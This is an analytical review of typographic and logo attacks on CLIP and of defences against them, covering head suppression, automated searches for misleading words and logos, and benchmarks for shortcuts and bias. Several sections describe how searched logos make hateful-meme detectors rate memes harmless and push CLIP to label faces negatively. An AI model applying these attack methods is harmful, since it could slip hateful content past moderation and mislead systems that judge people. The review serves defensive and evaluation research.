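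The normalised Text Attribution Score uses pictures with a word in the margin, where the position of the text is known. Let $g_j$ measure how well the content at position $j$ matches the feature, and let $a_j$ be the attention weight there. The feature's activation is $b=\sum_j a_jg_j$. If the raw attention score of position $j$ goes up slightly, $b$ changes at the rate

$$a_j(g_j-b)$$

If two patches in a picture where $b$ is 1 each have a weight of 0.2, the head attends to both equally, but a patch with $g_j=3$ has a rate of 0.4 and one with $g_j=1$ has a rate of zero. The researchers set negative rates to zero and average the rest over the text patches ($T$) and over the other patches ($O$). The score is $T/(T+O)$, so a feature that depends only on the writing gets 1.

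A head's score is the average of its features' scores. The researchers selected heads whose Clarity Score was more than one standard deviation below their layer's mean, or whose attribution score was far enough above the layer's mean. In those heads, they moved all of the class token's attention onto itself, so that it receives no information from the patches.

They also built a gate that suppresses a selected head only when it is unusually active. For each head, they measured $\varphi$, the length of its contribution to the class token, on pictures without text and recorded the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The gate suppresses the head if $(\varphi-\mu)/\sigma$ exceeds a threshold. Choosing this threshold required labelled pictures with misleading words, although finding the heads by Clarity Score did not.

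### Is the improvement really 46.9%?

The table shows accuracy in per cent, with heads chosen by Clarity Score and no gate. RTA-100, Disentangling (Materzyńska and colleagues' photographs) and PAINT contain objects with notes. An image-editing model made the pictures in the fourth column by adding neon signs, billboards and other realistic text.

| Model | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | Edited ImageNet-100 | Clean |
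|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 56.4 → 66.1 | 46.2 → 86.2 | 59.1 → 67.3 | 54.6 → 73.2 | 74.8 → 74.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | 54.6 → 66.2 | 46.2 → 70.0 | 60.9 → 67.3 | 58.2 → 72.8 | 79.9 → 79.6 |
| ViT-H/14 | 53.4 → 75.2 | 39.4 → 86.2 | 50.9 → 76.4 | 56.6 → 79.9 | 83.8 → 83.3 |
| ViT-g/14 | 50.2 → 67.2 | 53.8 → 86.2 | 54.5 → 72.7 | 56.9 → 75.4 | 83.8 → 83.0 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 60.9 → 74.7 | 42.5 → 83.1 | 50.0 → 70.9 | 62.4 → 75.2 | 85.4 → 82.1 |

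*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* claims "up to 46.9% improvement" in its abstract, with a loss of up to 1% in accuracy on clean pictures. The 46.9 is in percentage points and is a single result, for ViT-H/14 on Disentangling. The relative improvement would be about 119%. The 1% is an average over the five models. ViT-bigG/14 loses 3.3 points on clean pictures, or 0.4 with the gate. But the gate also reduces protection, lowering average accuracy on Disentangling, for example, from 82.4% to 76.8%.

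*Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, reports a higher accuracy for ViT-H/14 on Disentangling without any defence, 46.1% rather than 39.4%. The difference seems to come from the choice of pictures, since the percentages in that paper are consistent with a set of 180 and those in the table above with a set of 160. Without any defence, each of the five models gets 19 or 20 more pictures right in the larger set, so the extra 20 probably show objects without a misleading label. If so, 39.4% is the better measure of ViT-H/14's accuracy under attack.

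### Random directions work about as well

In that other paper, Liu and colleagues draw random vectors in each head's output space, treat them as features, and calculate the same kind of attribution score without using the encoders. Finding the heads takes 1,280 pictures and less than a minute on one graphics card. The table shows averages over the same five models, with every method tested on the same pictures. Defense-Prefix, Azuma and Matsui's method, learns a token to put before the class name.

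| Method | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | Edited ImageNet-100 | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1 | 51.3 | 54.8 | 57.7 | 81.5 |
| Defense-Prefix | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 70.1 | 81.4 |
| *Dyslexify*, rerun | 67.0 | 67.6 | 70.1 | 72.8 | 81.3 |
| Random vectors | 71.7 | 78.7 | 74.7 | 77.0 | 81.0 |

The rerun of *Dyslexify* used a small sample of pictures to score the heads. The averages originally published in *Dyslexify* are one to three points higher than the rerun's on the three photographic sets, but still below those of the random vectors.

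With trained encoders and the same type of score, the averages were 70.8% on RTA-100 and 76.7% on the edited pictures. The encoders therefore add little or nothing to the defence when heads are chosen this way. They are more useful for showing what a head responds to, and the Clarity Score requires them.

Liu and colleagues explain the success of random vectors as a lottery. A head's output space is small, so among many random directions a few should happen to line up with a concept such as writing. If one direction in a hundred did, 299 draws would give a 95% chance of at least one hit. But their score averages over all the draws, including the misses, so there may be a simpler explanation. For a random direction, the expected positive attribution of patch $j$ is proportional to

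$$a_j\lVert v_j-o\rVert$$

where $v_j$ is what the head extracts from the patch and $o$ is the head's total output. The average attribution is then high wherever the head attends strongly to a patch whose content stands out, and no single draw has to match a concept. (The published score takes a ratio for each vector before averaging, so this is only approximate.) It would also explain why accuracy on RTA-100 hardly changed between random seeds.

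### Steering features instead of heads

Joseph and colleagues' sparse autoencoder works on the output vector of a whole layer. Suppressing one of its features removes the content whichever head supplied it, so their results don't identify which heads read text. Across their three tasks, which covered writing, background and hair colour, suppression worked best in the middle layers.

They also measured how precisely each feature controls CLIP's output by setting the feature to a high value and recording how the probabilities of 5,000 words changed. A feature that moves all the probability to one word scores 1, and one that spreads it evenly over $n$ words scores $1/n$. In a late layer, 1,322 of 12,000 features scored above 0.1, and about 100 were close to 1, including one that reliably produced "dragon". Most features had weak or diffuse effects, which suggests that a defence has to suppress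 many of them together.

This method is hard to rank against the others. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* leaves it out of the experiments because of code availability problems, and describes the method's published results as comparable to those of Defense-Prefix.

### Do the heads only read?

Suppressing the chosen heads lowers accuracy on clean pictures only slightly, so they can't be essential for recognising ImageNet's objects. They may still do something besides read. Other heads may supply the same information when these are suppressed, or these heads may matter for tasks that nobody tested.

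For each of the five models, the Clarity Score paper compared the selected heads with 20 random sets of late heads, each as large as the selected set. On average, suppressing the random sets changed accuracy on pictures edited to include misleading words by between −5 and +8 points and lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 4 to 12 points. The selected heads clearly stand out from these averages. But the best random sets still raised accuracy on the edited pictures by 12 to 17 points, so a gain in accuracy isn't enough to show that a particular group of heads reads.

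The selected heads also seem to respond more to the look of writing than to words. Replacing the words in the images used to score heads with scrambled letter shapes gave nearly the same ranking in ViT-B/16 (rank correlation 0.98) and a similar one in ViT-H/14 (0.79). In ViT-B/16, even a blank margin gave a ranking that predicted fairly well which heads were worth suppressing, so some of its "reading" heads may just respond to borders. In ViT-H/14, margins without letters gave a much worse ranking.

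The shortcut makes the Clarity Score less reliable when the scoring pictures share words. CLIP gives pictures with the same word similar vectors, so a feature for that word looks like a feature for an object. When the researchers put words from a set of only five on the pictures, the correlation between the Clarity Score and the effect of suppressing each head fell from 0.61 to 0.17 in ViT-B/16 and from 0.28 to zero in ViT-H/14. Measuring similarity with DINOv2, an image model trained without captions, avoided the problem.

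To measure how much reading ability is lost, *Dyslexify* gives the models cropped pictures of words and a short list of candidates for each.

| Model | Words read correctly, before → after |
|---|---|
| ViT-B | 55.5% → 25.0% |
| ViT-L | 65.8% → 35.5% |
| ViT-H | 63.5% → 51.3% |
| ViT-G | 65.1% → 51.4% |
| ViT-bigG | 74.8% → 54.5% |

ViT-B lost more than half of its reading accuracy and ViT-H lost about a fifth, yet both gained 20 to 21 points on ImageNet-100 images with added words. A model can thus become much harder to mislead while keeping most of its ability to read, but this also means the remaining heads still pass on information about written words. After Liu and colleagues suppressed the heads they had found in ViT-H/14, the model still answered with the written word on 14.4% of RTA-100, down from 42.0%.

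An attacker might be able to exploit any sensitivity to written words that remains. *Dyslexify* did not test attacks designed to get around its defence, on the grounds that written words can't be optimised with gradients. But an attacker can try many words, fonts and positions and keep the ones that work, much as Goh and colleagues searched for effective words.

### Larger models, real photographs and assistants

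The defences don't get weaker as CLIP models grow, but the choice of heads becomes less certain. With a large set of scoring pictures, the Clarity Score's ranking correlated at 0.71 with the measured effects of single heads in ViT-B/16, but at only 0.40 in ViT-H/14. In ViT-bigG/14, suppressing the selected heads beat the best of the 20 random sets by just 0.2 points on the edited pictures, though it reduced performance on clean pictures less than most random sets did.

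The gains on photographs are encouraging because the researchers chose the heads using printed words added to images by a program. But the photographic sets are small. On PAINT, which has 110 pictures, the 95% interval for ViT-L/14's gain runs from −2.7 to +15.5 points. None of the three papers on suppressing heads reports results on SCAM, the largest and most varied of these collections. Their main experiments also use LAION-trained models, so we don't yet know how well the method works on OpenAI's original models, which written words mislead more often.

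Assistants are a harder case because many pass all the patch vectors to a language model, not just a class token. Liu and colleagues tested three families of assistants on RIO-Bench, a set of questions about pictures with misleading words. They zeroed the selected heads' output at every position in the image encoder. The averages over the easy, medium and hard questions were as follows.

| Assistant | Before | After |
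|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 4B | 62.95% | 63.92% |
| Qwen3-VL, 8B | 70.11% | 71.69% |
| Qwen3-VL, 30B | 64.98% | 66.11% |
| InternVL3.5, 8B | 58.24% | 58.47% |
| InternVL3.5, 14B | 53.07% | 53.08% |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 44.35% | 46.07% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 48.24% | 49.78% |

The gains are small compared with the accuracy lost to misleading words, although Liu and colleagues call them substantial. The larger Gemma model answers about 95% of the questions correctly when the pictures have no misleading words. Adding such words lowers its accuracy by 46 points, and suppression recovers about 1.5 of them.

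*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, from the same group, adds a control that weakens the result further. In the larger Gemma model, switching off a random set of heads helped as much as switching off the selected ones on easy and medium questions. Switching off the selected heads helped more only on the hard questions, by 0.9 points, and the comparison used a single random set.

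The larger Qwen3-VL models and Gemma improved in both papers, so the encoder's heads probably contribute to their errors. In the 8-billion-parameter InternVL model, the nine selected heads were often more active than on text-free pictures, and the gate switched off about two of them for each picture, but the model's accuracy barely changed.

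## Logos, misspellings and watermarks, and judgments about people

The attacks described so far mostly used a word that names one of the candidate labels. Misspelt words, words that only suggest a label, and logos without letters can also change CLIP's output. Nobody can list all these cues in advance, which makes them harder to guard against. They are a particular problem when someone uses CLIP to judge people, because a badge or slogan in the frame can change the label CLIP gives the person.

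### Searching for misleading cues

Researchers had already found one such cue by hand, a watermark in Chinese characters that pushes models toward ImageNet's "carton" class. In *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, Qraitem and colleagues automated the search. They used CLIP to pick about 87,000 logos and other graphics out of CC12M, the dataset built without a CLIP filter, then used a text detector to get graphics with text, graphics without text, and the text on its own. They removed any text that exactly matched a class name because using it would be an ordinary typographic attack.

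To find cues for a class such as "Japan", they pasted each candidate onto a few pictures of other classes and kept the candidates that most often changed the label to "Japan". They then looked for the best position and measured the success rate on new pictures. The table shows some of the cues they found.

| Target class | Text alone | Graphics with text | Graphics without text |
|---|---|---|---|
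| Japan | "J^P^N", "katsu" | "Japan Cloud" | red-and-white designs |
| Brown hair | "cRown" | brand names with "Brown" in them | brown logos, animal symbols |
| Boeing | "BING", "bofing" | "The Boring Company" | round or wing-like basketball logos |
| Airbus | "ABUS" | "Abacus", "Arbys" | the Airbus logo, a Wi-Fi icon |

Some of the text works through spelling and some through meaning, which fits the earlier evidence that CLIP's image encoder represents both. "BING" looks a bit like "Boeing", while "katsu" doesn't resemble "Japan" but is a Japanese dish. For the class "smiling", one of the most effective words was "Small". The shared letters seem a more likely reason than the one Qraitem and colleagues give, which is that the words often occur together.

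A filter that matches exact class names would miss all the text in the second column. One that allows small spelling differences would catch "bofing" but not "katsu".

### How often the cues work

Qraitem and colleagues tested the cues on five tasks from four datasets, although the abstract refers to five datasets: gender and age (both from the FairFace collection of faces), smiling (CelebA), aircraft (FGVC Aircraft) and countries (Country211). Each cue was about a tenth of the picture's size.

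Because a pasted logo hides part of the picture, they also made a copy of each test picture with a blank mask in place of the cue. They calculated the attack success rate only over pictures whose masked copy the model still labelled correctly, so a success can't come from covering up the object alone. This rule also drops pictures that the model mislabels even without the cue, so the rates apply only to pictures it would otherwise label correctly.

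Success rates reached 90% for some combinations of model and cue. Text alone worked best, followed by graphics with text, then graphics without text. In their conference slides, Qraitem and colleagues also report that their text worked better than the typographic attacks of Azuma and Matsui, who wrote out a class name picked at random. The search picked the most effective strings from a very large pool, which helped its text do better even though a class name should be the most direct cue.

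OpenAI's CLIP was the easiest to mislead. LLaVA and SigLIP did somewhat better, and about equally well. Among the CLIP models, ViT-L/14 was more vulnerable to text than the smaller ones. Qraitem and colleagues attribute this to its being better at reading.

A model trained on DataComp's selection was only slightly more robust than one trained on LAION-400M. LAION-400M's builders had also filtered it with CLIP, although Qraitem and colleagues call it uncurated. This comparison of two filtering methods therefore doesn't show how filtered data compares with unfiltered data.

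Cues found with one model also worked on others, with up to 90% effectiveness. Effectiveness dropped most when the second model was SigLIP. An attacker can therefore search for logos on a public model and use them against a system they have never queried.

Cues worked less well when they were smaller or fainter. Both changes weakened text the least and graphics without text the most. Cues worked best at the top centre of the picture, perhaps because headlines and labels often appear there.

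When Qraitem and colleagues pasted both text and a graphic onto a picture, the success rate approached 100% in some cases. They take this as a sign that the two kinds of cue reinforce each other, but the rate could also be that high without reinforcement. If each cue works on 70% of pictures and their failures are independent, at least one would work on 91%.

The attacks succeeded more often on faces than on aircraft or countries. *Supplementary for Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* (Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this is because web text often accompanies content about people, while telling aircraft apart depends on fine visual detail. The number of classes may also matter. Gender and smiling have two classes each, so any change of label counts as a success, whereas Country211 has 211 countries, so the label can easily change to one that isn't the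 target.

### How much of a logo's effect comes from its lettering

The classification rates for each kind of cue appear only in charts, but the supplement gives exact figures for another task. Qraitem and colleagues attacked a system that finds the best caption for a photograph in Flickr30k:

| Cue | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Graphics with text | 83.4% |
| Graphics without text | 63.8% |
| Text alone | 63.4% |

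Graphics with text had a success rate 19.6 percentage points higher than graphics without text, a gap equal to a little under a quarter of the rate for graphics with text. The two groups contain different logos, so the gap could partly reflect other differences, such as how many candidates the search had to choose from. It therefore doesn't establish that lettering accounts for about a quarter of a logo's effect.

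The groups also aren't cleanly separated. Some of the lettered graphics are close to ordinary typographic attacks, such as "Japan Cloud", which contains the full class name. Including them makes lettering look more important than it is for a typical logo. A text detector can also miss stylised letters, so some of the "graphics without text" may have contained a few, which would make lettering look less important than it is.

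The ranking also changes with the task. Text alone was the most effective cue in classification but no better than wordless graphics in caption retrieval, so the one-quarter figure is at best a rough estimate for one task. The evidence is stronger that graphics can mislead CLIP without readable words, and that graphics with words tend to mislead it more often.

A better test would compare a logo with a copy whose letters are painted over in the background colour, as Westerhoff and colleagues did with handwritten notes in SCAM. Qraitem and colleagues don't report such a test.

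Even that test would not entirely separate a logo from language. Web captions often name the brand, so a model can learn to connect a wordless symbol and its written version with the same name. *Vision Language Models Map Logos to Text via Semantic Entanglement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that image-and-language assistants produce brand names or other text when shown logos that contain no words. A familiar logo may therefore keep much of its association with the brand's name even after its letters are removed.

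### Describing the logo in the prompt

One defence against typographic attacks is to mention the writing in the prompt, for example "a photo of a dog with cat written on it". This doesn't work directly for a logo, which may contain no words to quote. Qraitem and colleagues used a captioning model to describe the graphic and added the description to the class prompts. One description, "a yellow sign with a black hazard symbol", covered only the graphic's appearance. To defend LLaVA, they asked LLaVA itself to describe any text or graphics in the picture.

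The defence lowered attack success by up to 15%. It isn't clear whether that means percentage points or a share of the original rate, but an attack that succeeded 80% of the time would still succeed 65% or 68% of the time. The defence helped least with graphics that contain no text, which were the weakest cues but are harder to detect and describe. To use it, a system that now runs only CLIP would also have to run a detector and a captioning model on every picture.

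### Logos that make hateful memes look harmless

In *SLANT*, an earlier study of logos in more practical settings, the same group (Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues, 2024) pasted each logo from a similar collection into the top-left corner of a set of pictures. They ranked the logos by how often the model then gave a chosen label, kept the top 50, and removed by hand any that showed the target itself, such as a logo with a traffic light. This manual check took less than two minutes per task.

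One of the labels was "harmless". The study tested three systems that detect hateful memes from CLIP's image and text features, using a standard collection of memes that attack people for their religion, race, sex or disability. As more logos were added in the corners, up to four, the accuracy of two of the systems fell toward 50%, and they caught almost none of the hateful memes. These systems also process the meme's wording with CLIP's text encoder, so the logos outweighed the evidence from the wording too.

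Qraitem and colleagues saw no clear connection between harmlessness and the logos, one of which was Motorola's. Randomly chosen logos placed in the same corners had little effect, so it is unlikely that these logos worked by covering part of the meme or because any logo makes a meme look like an advertisement.

The random logos are also useful for judging the risk in ordinary use. Most logos that happen to be in a picture will probably change the score little on average, but someone who searches tens of thousands can find a few that change it a great deal. The average could hide some variation, however, if some random logos raised the score and others lowered it.

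The study tested two defences that need no training. One averages CLIP's output over ten crops of the picture (the corners and the centre, each also mirrored), so a logo in one corner appears in only some of them. The other finds logos with an object detector and masks them. Cropping generally worked better on ImageNet photographs, but masking worked better on memes, because cropping can cut off the words that make a meme hateful. Neither defence fully restored performance in every case.

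### Words and logos that change judgments about people

Qraitem and colleagues also searched for logos that make CLIP describe people in negative terms. They asked GPT-4 for pairs of opposite adjectives, such as "innocent" and "criminal", and had CLIP choose which adjective in each pair better fit faces from the FairFace and UTKFace datasets. They tested two ViT-B/32 models, OpenAI's original and one trained on LAION data.

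With enough logos in the corners of the image, CLIP chose the negative adjective for almost every face, averaged over the adjective pairs. In one setting, a single logo raised the rate for "greedy" by about 40 percentage points and the rate for "cruel" by almost 60, to nearly 100%. The Adidas logo was among those that made CLIP label people greedy.

These rates overstate how strongly CLIP associates the person with the adjective, because there were only two options and no way to indicate that a face shows neither. The rate for "cruel" must have been around 40% even without a logo. The faces and options stayed the same, though, so the increase must come from the logos.

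The effect carried over to LLaVA, which uses CLIP's image encoder. Qraitem and colleagues asked it questions such as whether a person was greedy or generous, and the logos they had found with CLIP made the negative answer more common. The language model therefore didn't fully correct for the logos' effect on the encoder. Cropping reduced the effect more than masking did.

CLIP can associate written words with groups of people. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh and colleagues compared pictures of single words, using the image-based word embeddings described earlier. "Terrorist" and "Muslims" had a cosine similarity of 0.52, the highest they observed between "Terrorist" and any word that doesn't contain "terror".

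The figure doesn't come from the shared black-on-white lettering, because the average word picture is subtracted from these embeddings. Spelling is also unlikely to explain it, because the two words share few letters. The ranking is more informative than the number, since there is no natural threshold at which 0.52 becomes alarming.

Goh and colleagues also found a neuron that responds to pictures of the words "Terrorism", "Attack" and "Horror", and also of "Islam", "Allah" and "Muslim". Another neuron, for immigration, responds to Latin America. These results suggest that the word "Muslim" on a banner or a charity's jacket could move a picture's vector toward "terrorist", regardless of who is in the picture. The results concern words and neurons, so they don't show that CLIP labels photographs of Muslims as terrorists.

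Some labels people might apply to a face draw on similar associations. Goh and colleagues worked out which image neurons contribute most to different emotion prompts. They found that "accepted" drew on a neuron for LGBT content, which responds to rainbow flags and to the written word "LGBT". "Stressed" and "anxious" drew on a neuron for mental illness, which responds strongly to words such as "psychology" and "therapy" and more weakly to sad faces. A portrait of a cheerful therapist in front of her practice's sign might therefore score higher for "anxious" than the same portrait against a plain wall, though nobody seems to have tested this.

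### What a bias audit of portraits measures

A bias audit typically runs a model on portraits of people from different groups and compares the scores or labels. If the portraits contain badges, slogans or captions, part of the difference may come from these rather than the faces.

Suppose a badge raises the share of people that CLIP labels "criminal" by 40 percentage points, and that it appears in 30% of the portraits of group A and 10% of those of group B. If CLIP treats the faces in both groups identically, the audit will still find a gap of

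$$(0.30-0.10)\times 0.40 = 0.08$$

or 8 points. If the badge were more common in group B instead, it could hide a real difference of the same size. (These numbers are invented, and a typical badge would probably have a much smaller effect than a logo chosen by a search.)

There is good evidence that other things in the frame distort audits in this way. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2025) examined four collections of photographs used to measure gender bias. A classifier given only a list of the objects in each photograph guessed the person's gender correctly 71% to 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Blacking out 10% of the objects changed the bias score of CLIP's ViT-B/32 by an average of 16.6%. Across all the changes tested, the score shifted by up to 43% for CLIP models and up to 175% for assistants.

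These are relative changes, so they can look large when the original bias is small. For example, a rise from 0.02 to 0.03 is a 50% change. Hirota and colleagues left out assistants' near-zero scores for this reason, but the largest percentages still call for some caution.

They tested colour, lighting, objects and background, but not embedded text. Some of the effects they measured may still come from writing, since blurring a background also blurs any signs in it. A brief search found no audits that control for embedded text separately, though some may exist, so the size of the problem in real audits is unknown. It is probably small for collections of tightly cropped faces, which leave little room for writing, and larger for press photographs, campaign pictures and staff portraits.

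An auditor could measure how much writing and logos affect CLIP's judgments about people by scoring each portrait twice, once intact and once with the writing and logos painted over. Adding the same badge to portraits from every group would also show whether the badge's effect on CLIP's scores depends on the face.

The audit should still report results for the original images alongside the painted-over ones. If people in one group more often wear name tags or stand near signs that CLIP associates with something bad, a system that uses CLIP will treat them worse in practice, even if it treats the faces alike. That harm needs a different remedy, because balancing the faces in the training data would do little to change how a model responds to a badge.

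## What ImageNet-era benchmarks vary and what they leave out

Standard tests for shortcuts change the background of a picture or compare pictures of men and women, but, like bias audits of portraits, they don't control the writing. CLIP can therefore do well on them and still mistake an apple labelled "iPod" for an iPod. One test built around ImageNet does include text, but the text is a watermark on every picture in Chinese characters, whose meaning CLIP probably can't read.

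### Worst-group accuracy

To calculate worst-group accuracy, researchers divide the test pictures into groups by their correct label $y$ and by some other attribute $a$, such as the background. If $\hat{y}$ is the model's prediction, the score is

$$\min_{y,a}\;P(\hat{y}=y\mid y,a)$$

or the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Three well-known benchmarks for shortcuts vary the following:

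| Benchmark | Task | Attribute that varies |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | tell waterbirds from landbirds | land or water behind the bird |
| CelebA | identify a celebrity's hair colour | the person's gender |
| ImageNet-9 | sort objects into nine broad classes | the background |

Waterbirds consists of birds cut out of one collection of photographs and pasted onto backgrounds from another. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each type have the matching background. In CelebA, men with blond hair are rare, so a classifier trained on it can learn to use gender as a cue for hair colour. For ImageNet-9, researchers usually report how far accuracy falls when they place each object on a background from a random class instead of one from its own class.

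An average can hide a very weak group. Yang, Nushi and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning*, tested two of OpenAI's CLIP models on Waterbirds without any further training:

| Group | ResNet-50 | ViT-L/14, higher resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 93.4% | 99.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 44.9% | 90.2% |
| Waterbirds on land | 59.0% | 34.0% |
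| Waterbirds on water | 91.6% | 55.6% |

The ResNet-50 averages 90.8% accuracy, although it classifies fewer than half of the landbirds on water correctly. Yang and colleagues follow the usual practice of weighting each group's accuracy by its share of the training set, and landbirds on water make up only 4% of that set.

### How a text shortcut escapes the score

Suppose that 5% of the pictures in one group contain a word that names the wrong class, and that the word always wins. If the model labels 80% of the other pictures correctly, its accuracy on the whole group is

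$$0.95\times 0.80+0.05\times 0=0.76$$

A score of 76% instead of 80% could just mean that the group is slightly harder. If the researchers treat text as a separate attribute, the pictures with a conflicting word form their own group, and the worst-group accuracy is 0%.

The effect can also disappear from the score. If 5% of the images of landbirds on land contained a word that always made the ResNet-50 above misclassify them, its accuracy on that group would fall from 93.4% to 88.8%. Its worst-group accuracy would still be 44.9%, because landbirds on water would still be the worst group.

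To show how writing in pictures affects accuracy, a benchmark has to record how the written word relates to the correct label, not only whether the picture contains writing. Suppose that accuracy is 80% on pictures without writing, and that a matching word raises it to 100% while a conflicting word lowers it to 60%. If matching and conflicting words are equally common, average accuracy on pictures with writing is also 80%, so recording only whether writing is present would hide both effects.

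Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) describe a related problem with worst-group accuracy in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. In their UrbanCars dataset, both the background and an object beside the car predict the type of car in 95% of the training pictures. A standard ResNet-50 does worst when both cues are misleading, so worst-group accuracy reflects only that group and doesn't show how much the model relies on either cue separately. Li and colleagues instead measured how far accuracy fell from its ordinary level in each case. It fell 15 points when only the background was misleading, 11 when only the object was, and 69 when both were.

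They also found that reducing one shortcut can strengthen another. Group DRO, a training method that minimises the loss on the worst group, needs labels for the attribute that defines the groups. With labels for the background only, it cut the background gap from 15 points to 4 but increased the object gap from 11 to 27. All four methods that used labels for one cue increased reliance on the other. If the same happens with writing, training a model to ignore backgrounds could make it rely more on words. UrbanCars can't show this directly because its second cue is an object, although some of the objects are stop signs and street signs, which have writing on them.

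More data of the same kind won't necessarily reveal an unlabelled cue. If every waterbird in a collection had both a lake behind it and the word "waterbird" in the corner, no one could tell from the pictures alone which cue would stay reliable elsewhere. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) cites the general result that a shortcut can't be identified from the training data without extra information, such as group labels.

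### What these benchmarks show for CLIP

CLIP relies on backgrounds. The accuracy of Yang and colleagues' ResNet-50 fell by 49 points for landbirds and 33 for waterbirds when the background didn't match the bird. In *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, Ranasinghe, McKinzie and colleagues (2022) trained their own version of CLIP and found drops of about 32 to 33 points for both.

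The larger ViT-L/14 has a lower worst-group accuracy than the ResNet-50 (34.0% compared with 44.9%), yet the background affects it less. Changing the background lowers its accuracy by 9 points for landbirds and 22 for waterbirds. Its main problem is answering "landbird" too often, even when the bird is on water. So a low worst-group accuracy doesn't directly measure reliance on the background, even though that is the one attribute Waterbirds varies.

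Yang and colleagues expected CLIP to do worse on CelebA's images of men with blond hair, as models trained on that dataset often do, but its accuracy didn't fall for this group. They left CelebA out for this reason and give no figures. A shortcut that classifiers learn from a labelled dataset therefore doesn't have to appear in CLIP, which learned from other pictures and from captions.

CLIP also does fairly well on variants of ImageNet. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy two models of similar size lost in Li and colleagues' tests. One was trained on ImageNet's labels, and the other is OpenAI's CLIP, used zero-shot.

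| Test | What changes | Trained on ImageNet (ViT-L/16) | CLIP (ViT-L/14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | background | 6.5 | 3.7 |
| Stylized ImageNet | texture | 61.4 | 61.3 |
| ImageNet-R | artworks and other renditions | 53.2 | 6.3 |
| ImageNet-W | Chinese watermark added | 6.1 | 4.5 |

CLIP lost less accuracy than the other model on three of the tests and about as much on the fourth. But the same CLIP model chose the object over a handwritten word in only 40% of SCAM's photographs. Someone who saw only the four test results would miss this and could reasonably conclude that CLIP has fewer shortcuts.

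Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, object that such tests were designed around the mistakes of ImageNet-trained models, while CLIP may have learned different shortcuts from its own data. To look for these shortcuts, they collected animal photographs from iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife sightings, and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They kept the classes in which a LAION-trained CLIP model's accuracy varied by more than five percentage points between backgrounds. The resulting set, CounterAnimal, has about 13,000 photographs of 45 kinds of animal. The model recognised 98% of polar bears on snow but only 71% of those on grass.

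Other CLIP models, including OpenAI's, also did worse on the harder backgrounds, while ImageNet-trained models were less affected. The shared drop is good evidence that the problem isn't specific to the model Wang and colleagues used to choose the photographs. The comparison with ImageNet-trained models is weaker, because photographs chosen because they are hard for CLIP will tend to make CLIP look worse than models that weren't used to choose them.

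CounterAnimal still varies only the background, so it doesn't test for text either. CounterAnimal scores are also a poor guide to how easily written words mislead a model. OpenAI's ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 lose 23.5, 16.5 and 15.1 points of accuracy to unusual backgrounds, but 36, 58 and 59 points to SCAM's handwritten words.

### The watermark on ImageNet's cartons

Many of ImageNet's training pictures of cartons have a watermark of Chinese characters across the middle, which, according to Li and colleagues, names a carton factory or a person to contact there. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) also describes these watermarks and notes that many carton pictures have a domain name or timestamp in the bottom-right corner. It cites earlier work showing that VGG16, an older network trained on ImageNet, uses the Chinese characters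 to recognise cartons.

None of the carton pictures in ImageNet's validation set has this watermark, so the usual accuracy score doesn't reveal the shortcut. A ResNet-50 recognises only 48% of those cartons, compared with 76% of all validation pictures. Li and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the missing watermark, though cartons may also be hard to distinguish from similar classes.

To measure the shortcut, Li and colleagues created ImageNet-W by adding a half-transparent watermark to the centre of every validation picture. The watermark repeats the Chinese word for "shortcut" three times. If a model has learned to associate such marks with cartons, its overall accuracy should fall and its accuracy on cartons should rise.

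| Model | Overall accuracy lost (points) | Accuracy gained on cartons (points) | Rise in average "carton" probability, all pictures (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 26.7 | 40 | 7.56 |
| ViT-L/16, ImageNet | 6.1 | 34 | 0.82 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 4.5 | 12 | 0.01 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, LAION-400M | 4.9 | 12 | 0.03 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14, LAION-2B | 3.6 | 16 | 0.03 |

CLIP's overall loss of about four points is weak evidence of a carton shortcut. If the watermark had led CLIP to label many of those pictures as cartons, the average probability of "carton" should have risen by much more than 0.03 points. Most of the loss probably has another cause, such as the characters covering part of the object.

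The gain on cartons is better evidence, but it comes from only 50 pictures, the number ImageNet's validation set has for each class. A gain of 12 points therefore means six more correct answers, and 16 points means eight. All three CLIP models classified the same 50 pictures, so their results are not three independent tests.

The result is most convincing for the two LAION-trained models, which raised the probability they gave "carton" on the carton pictures by an average of 12 to 14 points. For OpenAI's model, the rise was less than two points, so some of the six changed answers may have been between labels with nearly equal probabilities. Li and colleagues also found pictures of cartons with similar watermarks in LAION. These pictures are a plausible source of the shortcut, though the paper shows only examples and doesn't count them.

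Nobody sorted LAION's pictures into ImageNet's classes, so CLIP must have learned from captions to associate the watermark with cardboard boxes. An English caption about cardboard boxes doesn't repeat the watermark's Chinese characters, so the association is probably the looser kind, like the one between the letters "Nike" and captions about running shoes.

### How a watermark differs from a word

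Li and colleagues tried other watermarks on the ResNet-50 to see whether the content mattered:

| Watermark | Overall accuracy lost (points) | Accuracy gained on cartons (points) |
|---|---|---|
| "Shortcut" in Chinese, three times | 26.6 | 40 |
| "Shortcut" in Korean | 12.3 | 34 |
| The numbers one to six in Chinese | 6.1 | 22 |
| "Shortcut" in Japanese | 2.7 | 18 |
| "Shortcut" in English | 6.4 | 8 |
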